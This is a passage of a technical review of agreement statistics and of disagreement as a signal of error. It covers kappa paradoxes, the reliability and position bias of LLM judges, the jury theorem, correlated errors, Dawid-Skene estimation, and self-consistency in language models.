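Shankar and Bangdiwala compared several coefficients on 14 constructed tables to find out which is best. They recommend Bangdiwala's B, which was the most stable and usually stayed close to observed agreement. B is the sum of the squared counts of items on which the raters agree, one count per label, divided by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each label. However, the tables had no true reliability to compare B with, and closeness to observed agreement is an odd standard for a statistic meant to correct observed agreement. In Gwet's example, B is 0.94 even though the raters never agreed on a no.

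Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, ran an experiment in which they could calculate true reliability. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers and had set the lengths so that people would guess only between the longest bar and the second longest. Two people who were guessing should match on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the researchers calculated chance agreement as twice the share of pairs that matched on a wrong answer. They defined true reliability as observed agreement minus chance agreement. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how unevenly the right answers were distributed.

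| Coefficient | Share of variance in true reliability explained | Average value (true average 0.56) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pi, kappa and alpha | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, even though the other coefficients were designed to improve on it. Kappa did poorly mainly because of prevalence. Its average fell from 0.37 when the right answers were evenly split to 0.04 when they were split 99 to 1, although true reliability was 0.55 in both cases. Kappa's formula also estimated chance agreement at 0.57 on average, when the measured figure was 0.13. The amount of guessing depended instead on difficulty. Chance agreement rose from 0.02 on the easiest comparisons to 0.38 on the hardest, but none of the coefficients uses difficulty to estimate it.

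These results are good evidence that people guess far less than kappa's formula implies. They are weaker evidence about which coefficient to use, because that comparison depends largely on how true reliability is defined. Here it means how often raters agree without guessing, regardless of whether their labels separate the items, which is what kappa's defenders care about. The definition also omits the usual division by 1 minus chance agreement. At the experiment's average values, a coefficient based on the real amount of guessing would therefore still have given 0.64, where this definition gives 0.56. The method also treats every shared mistake as a coincidence. That may be safe for bars of nearly equal length, but two coders who misread the same instruction would make matching mistakes without guessing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that visual judgements by pairs of raters do not represent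 all rating tasks, and call for replications.

### What a single coefficient leaves out

Cicchetti and Feinstein responded to the paradoxes by reporting two figures, one for each label. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters label yes, divided by the total number of yes labels they gave. Negative agreement is the same calculation for no. For the table with 85 shared yes labels and five shared no labels, positive agreement is 170/180, or 0.94. Negative agreement is 10/20, or 0.50, so when one rater says no, the other agrees only half the time. With 45 shared labels of each kind, both figures are 0.90.

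Unlike 0.90 or 0.44, these figures show which label has the lower agreement. For the raters in Gwet's model, positive agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.17 as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, while negative agreement rises from 0.82 to 0.90. But neither positive nor negative agreement corrects for chance. Two raters who each said yes to a random 90% of items would have a positive agreement of 0.90 and a negative agreement of 0.10. Correcting 0.94 and 0.50 for these baselines gives 0.44 for both, which equals kappa and no longer shows the difference between the labels. The uncorrected pair and kappa are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

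With more than two labels, a coefficient also doesn't show which labels the raters confuse. Suppose two raters sort 90 comments into "cost", "waste" and "other", using each label 30 times, and disagree on 18 comments. Kappa is 0.70 if the disagreements are spread evenly over the six possible mismatches, and it is still 0.70 if all 18 are between "cost" and "waste". A researcher who only needs to separate "other" from the rest could merge those two labels. Kappa would then stay at 0.70 in the first case but rise to 1, perfect agreement, in the second.

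In a handbook chapter on annotation, Artstein adds that overall coefficients can hide differences in difficulty between items and differences between individual annotators. In this view, researchers should use agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to test whether a coding scheme passes or fails.

A coefficient also doesn't show whether disagreement is random or systematic, the difference that mattered most in the simulations by Reidsma and Carletta. They give a realistic example of coders overusing a label. "Yeah" in a conversation may signal agreement or only show that the person is listening, and a coder can easily favour one of these labels throughout. In the simulations, such overuse inflated the classifier's measured accuracy when kappa fell below a threshold, which was lower when the real pattern in the data was stronger. With a very strong pattern, the threshold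 was about 0.55. Replacing kappa with alpha made little difference.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If one coder often calls rhetorical questions yes/no questions, that pair of labels will be unusually common. Coders who disagree cannot have chosen the same label, and this alone creates an association, so a standard test of independence would find a pattern even in pure noise unless it allowed for the missing matches. The test is no use when the only labels are yes and no, because each coder's label on a disputed item determines the other's. In that case, it is better to compare how often each coder alone says yes. In the fourth row of the table of paradoxes, A alone said yes 35 times and B alone five times, which is hard to explain by random slips. An even split would be less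 informative, because it could come from noise or from two systematic errors that balance.

### Reliable judges that are wrong

A judge can also give highly reproducible verdicts for a bad reason. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. To measure test-retest reliability, they gave 16 or 17 of the judges the same items three to five times, at a setting that removes most randomness from the output, and calculated alpha across the runs. They also showed each pair of responses in both orders. A judge whose verdicts depended only on quality would choose the first response about half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of times a judge chose the first response.

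Repeating a question with the responses in the same order does not expose a judge model's position bias, because the judge makes the same error every time. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot responses that experts have compared in pairs, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.19). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.13. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, swapping the order of the responses changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of items, and its kappa with the reference labels was only 0.29.

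Validity also depends on what the verdicts are used for. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the reference labels are experts' preferences, but ranked 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be poor at judging correctness.

Norman and colleagues' most prominent finding is the gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, the best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 with the experts but a kappa of 0.511. The average gap across all judges was 39 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge reporting 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

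The arithmetic does not support this. If both of Gemini's figures described the same items, chance agreement would have to be (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 0.69. With two labels, both raters would have to use the same one about 81% of the time to reach that level. But Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as balanced between A, B and tie, and put chance agreement at about one third. With that baseline, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77, while a kappa of 0.511 implies an agreement of only 0.67. (They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact balance lowers it.)

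The gap probably arises because the two statistics cover different items. Exact match leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie. Norman and colleagues do not say that kappa leaves these out too, and they list the benchmark's format as A, B or tie, with all 2,391 comparisons included. Suppose the experts call a fifth of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between A and B, and a judge never says "tie" but matches 85% of the other verdicts. Exact match is then 0.85. Over all items, agreement is 0.68 and chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is 0.47. The gap is 38 points, almost the same as the reported average. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70 and the gap only 15 points.

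RewardBench provides a check because it has no ties and its randomised labels are evenly split. Chance correction there should produce an average gap of about 9 points between raw agreement and kappa, and the reported gap is about 10. So kappa on MT-Bench is probably low in large part because judges pick a winner where experts saw none. This weakness differs from agreeing by luck, and better handling of ties might fix it.

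### High agreement and useful evaluation

A judge that usually agrees with people can still produce misleading scores when its verdicts are added up. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge with agreement rate *r* can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a judge is right about 85% of its answers. If all the judge's mistakes are wrong answers marked correct, the model scores 85%. If they are all correct answers marked wrong, it scores 55%. Kappa is 0.58 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and neither value shows that the first score is 15 points too high and the second 15 points too low.

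If the judge is generous to one model and harsh to another, it can rank them incorrectly even when their true scores differ by nearly 30 points. New models often differ by only one or two points, so agreement alone can guarantee correct rankings only if it exceeds 99% on every model. This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also show how something similar can happen in practice when the models are better than the judge.

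Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X gets those 84 right and five more, so its true score is 89. It makes the same mistake as the judge on the other 11, so the judge gives it 95. Model Y gets the 84 right and ten more, for a true score of 94, but the judge gives it only 90. Y ranks below X because the judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is incorrect. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, to mark ten leading models of the time. The ranking changed a great deal, though it was not fully reversed.

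The usual remedy is to have people label a small sample, measure the judge's bias on it and correct the judge's scores for all the other answers. How much labelling this saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. At best, each human label becomes as useful as 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts exceeded this limit only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

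A judge with high agreement may not save any human labels. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts are correct on 82% of items and its average score is exactly right, but the verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. Correcting for chance is clearly useful here, because kappa is zero. When a judge approves answers at the same rate as they are correct, kappa equals *ρ*. A kappa of 0.5 would then make 100 human labels worth at most 133, and a kappa of 0.7 would make them worth at most 196.

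### What to report together

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts for every pair of labels. It takes little space, shows which labels the raters confuse and how often each rater uses them, and lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often fail to report several indices even though statisticians have recommended it since the 1990s. A reasonable minimum is:

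- Observed agreement and a named chance-corrected coefficient, calculated on the same items, with a note on how ties and missing ratings were handled.
- Agreement for each label, especially rare ones.
- Each rater's label rates, or the bias and prevalence indices if there are only two labels.
- A confidence interval. In the table with 85 shared yes labels, turning just two of the ten disagreements into shared no labels would raise kappa from 0.44 to 0.59.
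- Item-level ratings, so that others can see where the disagreements fall.

For LLM judges, Norman and colleagues also recommend swapping the order of responses, repeating the test at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Even if a judge's test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they would not call it reliable until its position bias had been shown to be below 0.10. These checks are sensible, though the cut-offs are conventions, like those for kappa.

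The right statistic also depends on the form of the ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly use kappa or the intraclass correlation for categorical and ordered ratings, and Pearson or Spearman correlations for continuous scores.

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret when compared with people's agreement with each other. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge of German law exam answers had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with human grading. Three people also graded each of 45 solutions without seeing who or what had written it, to check whether the judge differed from the graders more than they differed from one another. In an earlier study of German law exams that the paper cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 answers on a scale from 0 to 18,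 and the gap between the highest and lowest grade for an answer averaged 6.5 points. When people differ that much, even a good judge can be expected to have only a modest kappa with any one grader.

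## The mathematics linking disagreement to error

If an item has exactly one right answer and two raters answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show whether they are right without a further assumption, because both may have made the same mistake.

Disagreement also sets a minimum for error. If two raters disagree on 32% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 32%, so their average error rate is at least 16%. If 13 models split ten to three, at least three of them are wrong. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, since two raters who never disagree could both be wrong on every item. None of this holds for items with several defensible answers, such as the Maldives speech.

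### Two raters

Suppose raters A and B choose between two labels and are wrong on shares *e*₁ and *e*₂ of the items. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on a share *e*₁*e*₂. Otherwise, that share also depends on φ (phi), the correlation between their errors when each rater's answer is scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Independent errors give a φ of 0, and errors on exactly the same items give a φ of 1.

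A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is P(both wrong) − *e*₁*e*₂, and each standard deviation is √(*e*(1 − *e*)). Rearranging gives:

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

With only two labels, two raters who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, they disagree on a fraction *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2P(both wrong) of the items. The table shows the results when each rater is wrong on 20% of items.

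| φ | Both wrong | Disagree | Error rate when they agree | Share of A's errors that B disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0% | 32.0% | 5.9% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 25.6% | 9.7% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 19.2% | 12.9% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 16% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Raising φ from 0 to 0.4 more than doubles the error rate among agreed items, and B then misses over half of A's errors. Each disputed item is still as worth checking as before. Because the two raters are equally accurate, A is wrong on half of the disputed items in every row that has any. But there are fewer disputed items, and more of the errors are among the agreed items.

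Kappa is misleading as a warning of shared errors because it rises as the raters' errors become more correlated. If half the items are true yes items and mistakes are equally common on both labels, kappa is 0.36 when φ is 0 and 0.62 when φ is 0.4. Model M and its two reviewers in the first section show the same pattern. M's errors have a correlation of 0.86 with those of P, the reviewer with the higher kappa, and −0.25 with those of Q. A second rater helps only if it disputes wrong labels more often than right ones, which P did not do.

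A team without reference labels sees only the disagreement rate, and many combinations of error rate and φ produce the same rate. If the raters disagree on 19.2% of items, as in the third row, a team that assumed independent errors and equal accuracy would conclude that each rater was wrong on 10.8% of items, about half the true figure.

Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct label when there are more labels to choose from, provided that errors are spread across the wrong ones. Suppose two raters each mislabel 20% of items, independently of each other. If there are four labels and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, both raters would choose the same wrong label on only 1.3% of items. The error rate among items they agree on would be 2.0%, compared with 5.9% with two labels. Most of this benefit would disappear if nearly all the errors fell on the same wrong label.

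### Majority votes

The best-known result about panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then larger odd-sized groups are more likely to choose correctly than smaller ones, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With voters who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters, 94% with five and 98% with nine.

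If these assumptions held exactly, disagreement would seldom indicate much uncertainty. Suppose 13 such voters split ten to three and both options were equally likely beforehand. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and each vote against divides them by four. The seven-vote margin therefore makes the odds that the majority is right 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1. Anyone who treats a ten-to-three split as doubtful is assuming that the voters' errors are correlated or that some items are harder than others.

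The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their votes independent. Jurors who have never spoken may still have heard the same misleading witness, or share a language, a method or a noisy room. Such common causes usually make errors positively correlated, since one juror's mistake is evidence that something misled the others too.

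One repair is to assume that votes are independent only among cases with the same common causes. If jurors have all heard the same lying witness, for example, we learn nothing more about one juror's verdict from another's. But in those cases each juror is probably wrong more often than right, which violates Condorcet's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It describes a later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that requires voters to be competent more often than incompetent, but not in every kind of case. Under this theorem, larger groups still do better but do not become infallible, because their accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

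The correlation between errors does not show which sort of common cause is at work. Consider two sets of raters who are all right 80% of the time:

- Hard items: nobody makes a mistake on half of the items. On the other half, each rater independently has a 40% chance of error.
- Shared mistakes: every rater is wrong on the same 5.9% of items. On the rest, each independently has a 15% chance of error.

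In both sets, φ is 0.25 for every pair of raters.

| | Hard items | Shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters: share of items disputed | 24% | 24% |
| Two raters: error rate when they agree | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Nine raters: accuracy of the majority | 87% | 94% |
| Nine raters: error rate when unanimous | 0.03% | 21% |
| Very large panel: accuracy of the majority | 100% | 94% |

Two raters' answers aren't enough to tell these sets apart, even when the right answers are known. With nine raters, a unanimous answer in the first set is almost certainly right, because raters nearly always disagree on hard items. In the second set, more than a fifth of unanimous answers are wrong. Adding raters helps to find difficult items, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the raters share.

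### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as a correlated panel. The calculation starts from the average of *k* error scores. If the errors are independent and each has variance *v*, the variance of the average is *v*/*k*. If every pair has correlation φ, it is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Setting this equal to *v*/*n* and solving for *n* gives:

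effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. When φ is 0.4, three raters provide 1.7 effective votes, five provide 1.9 and nine provide 2.1. Even a thousand would provide fewer than 2.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) reports an average φ of 0.39 for nine LLM judges, which gives 2.2 effective votes.

The formula is older than language models. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a decision maker who consults several experts and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu mention 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. All of them had the same five pieces of information,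 and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the 13 forecasters were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

However, forecasts can be correlated because the forecasters are good. Two people who always predict correctly have perfectly correlated forecasts but no shared errors. Correlating errors, as Kohli does, is therefore a better way to find out whether a second opinion would catch mistakes than correlating answers. Identifying errors requires reference labels, so a team can't calculate its effective number of votes from agreement alone.

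Broomell and Budescu also model why experts' opinions are correlated. Each expert in the model takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical test results, and adds random noise. Experts who use similar weights give similar opinions, but so do experts with quite different weights if the cues are correlated. Noise lowers the correlation, so a low correlation is not always a good sign. A rater who sometimes answered at random would be less correlated with the others but also less accurate. Broomell and Budescu report a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate ones.

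The effective number of votes measures the precision of an average, and is only a rough guide to majority votes. In the table of hard items and shared mistakes, nine raters with a φ of 0.25 count as three effective votes. A majority of three independent raters with the same accuracy would be right 90% of the time, between the table's 87% and 94%. When unanimous, those three would be wrong 1.5% of the time, far from both the 0.03% and the 21% in the table. The effective number is therefore not a reliable way to judge how far to trust a unanimous panel.

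### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Researchers can sometimes use agreement between raters to estimate how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene devised the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They designed it for patient records, where answers contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable. The method is more careful than treating one rater as correct. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is never wrong biases the error rates calculated for everyone else.

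A simple case shows how to calculate raters' accuracy from their agreement rates. Suppose there are two labels, each rater is equally accurate on both, and errors are independent. A rater's skill is defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Twice the agreement rate of two raters, minus 1, then equals the product of their skills. If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's skill, 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

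Two raters would not be enough, because their one agreement rate cannot determine two unknown accuracies. Even with three raters, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the method must assume that raters do better than guessing.

The full model gives every rater a confusion matrix, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) defines as the probability of each label the rater might give for each possible true label. The matrix can describe a coder who often marks true "waste" comments as "cost" but rarely does the reverse. The algorithm usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for language models:

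1. Use the current confusion matrices and label frequencies to calculate the probability of each true label for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the matrices and frequencies. If an item has a 70% chance of being a true yes, it counts as 0.7 of a yes.

The steps repeat until the figures converge. The output includes a probability for each item's label, which could serve as an uncertainty score. The score for a split would depend on whether the dissenter is usually right or usually wrong.

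The method depends on raters' errors being independent among items with the same true label. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) calls this assumption "often overly simplistic". When it fails, the algorithm can overestimate the accuracy of raters who share errors. Suppose rater A is right on 90% of items and raters B and C on 80% each. A's errors are independent of theirs, but B's and C's errors are correlated (φ = 0.4). A then agrees with each of the others on 74% of items, while B and C agree with each other on 81%.

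| | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 89% |
| C | 80% | 89% |

The best rater now appears to be the worst. When B and C agree with each other and A dissents, A is right 57% of the time, but the model estimates this probability at about 6%. The three agreement rates fit the model perfectly, so nothing in the data shows that the assumption has failed.

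More raters make some failures detectable. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) looks for strong dependence between classifiers without using the correct answers, and extends the model to allow groups of classifiers with correlated errors. Missing ratings are a separate problem. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the original algorithm had no guarantee that the labels determine the error rates uniquely, though later methods address this.

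Another extension, GLAD, estimates both how easy each item is and how able each rater is. A rater's chance of being right depends on the product of the two, and is one half when the item's easiness is 0. This helps when raters' errors are correlated because some items are hard. It does not solve the problem of shared mistakes, because an item that every rater gets wrong in the same way produces the same labels as one that every rater gets right. Correlation can also make Dawid and Skene's simpler algorithm less accurate than a majority vote. For example, Kohli found that the algorithm was right on 70.7% of one dataset's items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

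### Committees and the split of entropy

Machine-learning researchers also use disagreement to decide which items people should label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed this in 1992 under the name query by committee. Suppose a program has to learn a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100, above which the right label is yes. If 40 is labelled no and 60 is labelled yes, the cut-off could be anywhere between them. The committee consists of models with different cut-offs in that range. They all label 30 no and 70 yes, and can disagree only about items between 40 and 60. Asking a person to label an item that splits the committee evenly rules out about half of the remaining cut-offs.

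Disagreement here means that the labels collected so far do not determine the answer, because one of the possible cut-offs is correct and the labels contain no noise. If some items had random labels and the models answered them at random, the committee would keep disagreeing on those items, and labelling them would provide no useful information.

Using each model's probabilities instead of a single label makes it possible to separate these cases. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For two labels, with a probability *p* of yes, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when the model is certain. Averaging the models' probabilities and taking the entropy of the result gives the total, which splits into two parts:

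total entropy = average entropy of the models + mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount that someone would learn about the answer by finding out which of the models to trust.

| First model's probability of yes | Second model's probability of yes | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
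| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged probability is 50% in each of the first three rows, so total entropy is the same for all three. In the first row, both models assign 50% to each answer, and knowing which model to trust would not help. In the second, the models are certain of opposite answers, so knowing which to trust would settle the question. Researchers often call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. Neither can reveal an error that all the models make with complete confidence, because the values in the last row would be the same if the correct answer were no.

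A team that collects one label from each model can't make this split. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the ordinary disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, much as total entropy does. The score that Nakamura and colleagues gave each text, 2*p*(1 − *p*), has the same limitation. With a large panel, an item would score about 0.5 whether every model answered at random or half were certain of yes and half of no. Distinguishing these cases requires each model's probabilities or several answers from each model, which is why Hamidieh and colleagues repeat their questions.

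### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two neural networks that are each wrong on 10% of items could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In 2020, however, Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained on separate samples of data disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when both networks had the same training data and differed only in random details, such as their initial weights or the order of the training examples. This would let a developer use the disagreement rate to estimate a network's error rate on new, unlabelled data.

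They also proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is the collection of networks that repeated training runs would produce. It is calibrated if its vote shares match how often each answer is right. For example, when 80% of the networks answer yes, the right answer is yes 80% of the time.

The proof groups items by vote share. Suppose there are 100 items on which 80% of runs answer yes. Two runs picked at random give different answers on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 of these, or 32 items. If the ensemble is calibrated, yes is right for 80 of the items and no for 20. A randomly chosen run is wrong on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, which is 16 + 16, or 32 errors. The two counts match because, in a calibrated ensemble, the right answer is yes as often as another run would vote yes. For a vote share of *q*, the disagreement rate and the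 error rate are both 2*q*(1 − *q*), and since they match at every vote share, they also match overall.

The equality holds across a group of items, not for each item. On each of those 100 items, two runs have a 32% chance of disagreeing, but the chance that a run is wrong is 20% on some items and 80% on others. The vote share alone can't distinguish these two kinds of items.

With two labels, the formula for two raters gives the theorem's equality between disagreement and error only if the second run repeats exactly half of the first run's errors. At an error rate of 20%, this corresponds to a φ of 0.375. Independent errors don't meet this condition, because two independent raters with that error rate disagree on 32% of items. A large panel of such raters would split about 80 to 20 on every item and the majority would always be right, so the 80% vote share would understate the majority's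 accuracy and would not be calibrated. If φ is above 0.375, the disagreement rate is lower than the error rate, which makes the runs look more accurate than they are.

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality mainly on image classifiers. In one experiment they trained 100 networks on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| What differed between runs | Average error rate | Average disagreement rate |
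| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The match was close, though disagreement understated error by about three points when the runs shared their training data, as one would expect if shared data lead to shared mistakes. Disagreement also tracked error across networks with different settings and on two other image collections. The match roughly held even for networks that were wrong on half or more of the images, so high accuracy alone does not explain it.

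The theorem does not explain why repeated training should produce a calibrated ensemble. It also concerns averages over many runs, so it does not explain why a single pair of networks usually came close to the average, even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated.

The equality would be most useful on unfamiliar data, where labels are scarce and errors more likely. Jiang and colleagues tried this with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training networks on one style and testing them on the others. For networks already trained on a large general image collection, the equality roughly held in all but three cases, which a developer without labels would not have known to distrust: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

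Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. In their version of the proof, the disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself, and calibration is the assumption that such predictions are right. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and a developer with labels could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

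Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the ordinary test images and a second collection that has the same categories but includes pictures from another source. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on the ordinary test images, and was worse overall on the second collection. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for the items that disagreement would flag and for the kind of data on which developers most need an estimate.

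In the same experiment, the error rate rose almost in a straight line on both collections as Kirsch and Gal included items with more disagreement. Disagreement can therefore help a person decide which items to review first, even when it gives the wrong error rate. It is not enough for deciding whether the unreviewed items are accurate enough to use.

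## Experiments on disagreement as a warning of model error

The experiments with image classifiers suggested that disagreement can rank items by risk of error even when it is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Experiments with language models test this directly. Researchers collect several answers to each question, score how much the answers differ without looking at the answer key, and then use the key to check whether wrong answers have higher disagreement scores than right ones. They usually report an AUROC, or the accuracy that remains after the system withholds its most disputed answers. The answers can come from one model asked repeatedly or from several models, and the two approaches detect different errors.

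### Asking one model several times

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed sampling several answers from a model and keeping the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Researchers have since used the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They drew five answers to each prompt from each model and took the most common as final. The final answer was wrong in 9.5% of the 421 cases where all five answers agreed, and in 61.6% of the 99 cases where they did not. Any disagreement was therefore a strong warning of error, but in 40 of the 101 errors all five answers matched.

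The AUROC was 0.80 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made only 14 errors. These figures are probably too favourable. Thirty of the prompts set a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits, and the researchers recorded only whether each response met it. They judged correctness by the same test, so the score for these prompts was partly based on whether the responses were correct. The AUROC was 0.96 on these prompts, but only 0.68 on arithmetic word problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

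Longer answers are harder to compare, because "Lima" and "The capital is Lima" differ in wording but not in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. In the version that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes, a small language model judges whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into the same group. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

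semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. Grouping these answers by meaning gives four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Because this exceeded the chosen threshold of 1.34, the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. The small model's own probabilities did not indicate the error, since it assigned almost all the probability to D when it gave that answer. Grouping by meaning adds little when answers are short, and Arana and colleagues found no measurable difference between semantic entropy and comparing final answers.

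Disturbing a model's internal calculations can also produce varied answers. Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, added random noise to the numbers a model passes from one step to the next, generated five lines of reasoning for each question, and counted how many reached the same answer. They tested five open models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives the error rates for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU.

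| Paths that agree | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | gpt-oss-20B, GSM8K | gpt-oss-20B, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 57% | 83% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 38% | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 22% | 36% | 16% | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 9% | 13% | 5% | 61% |

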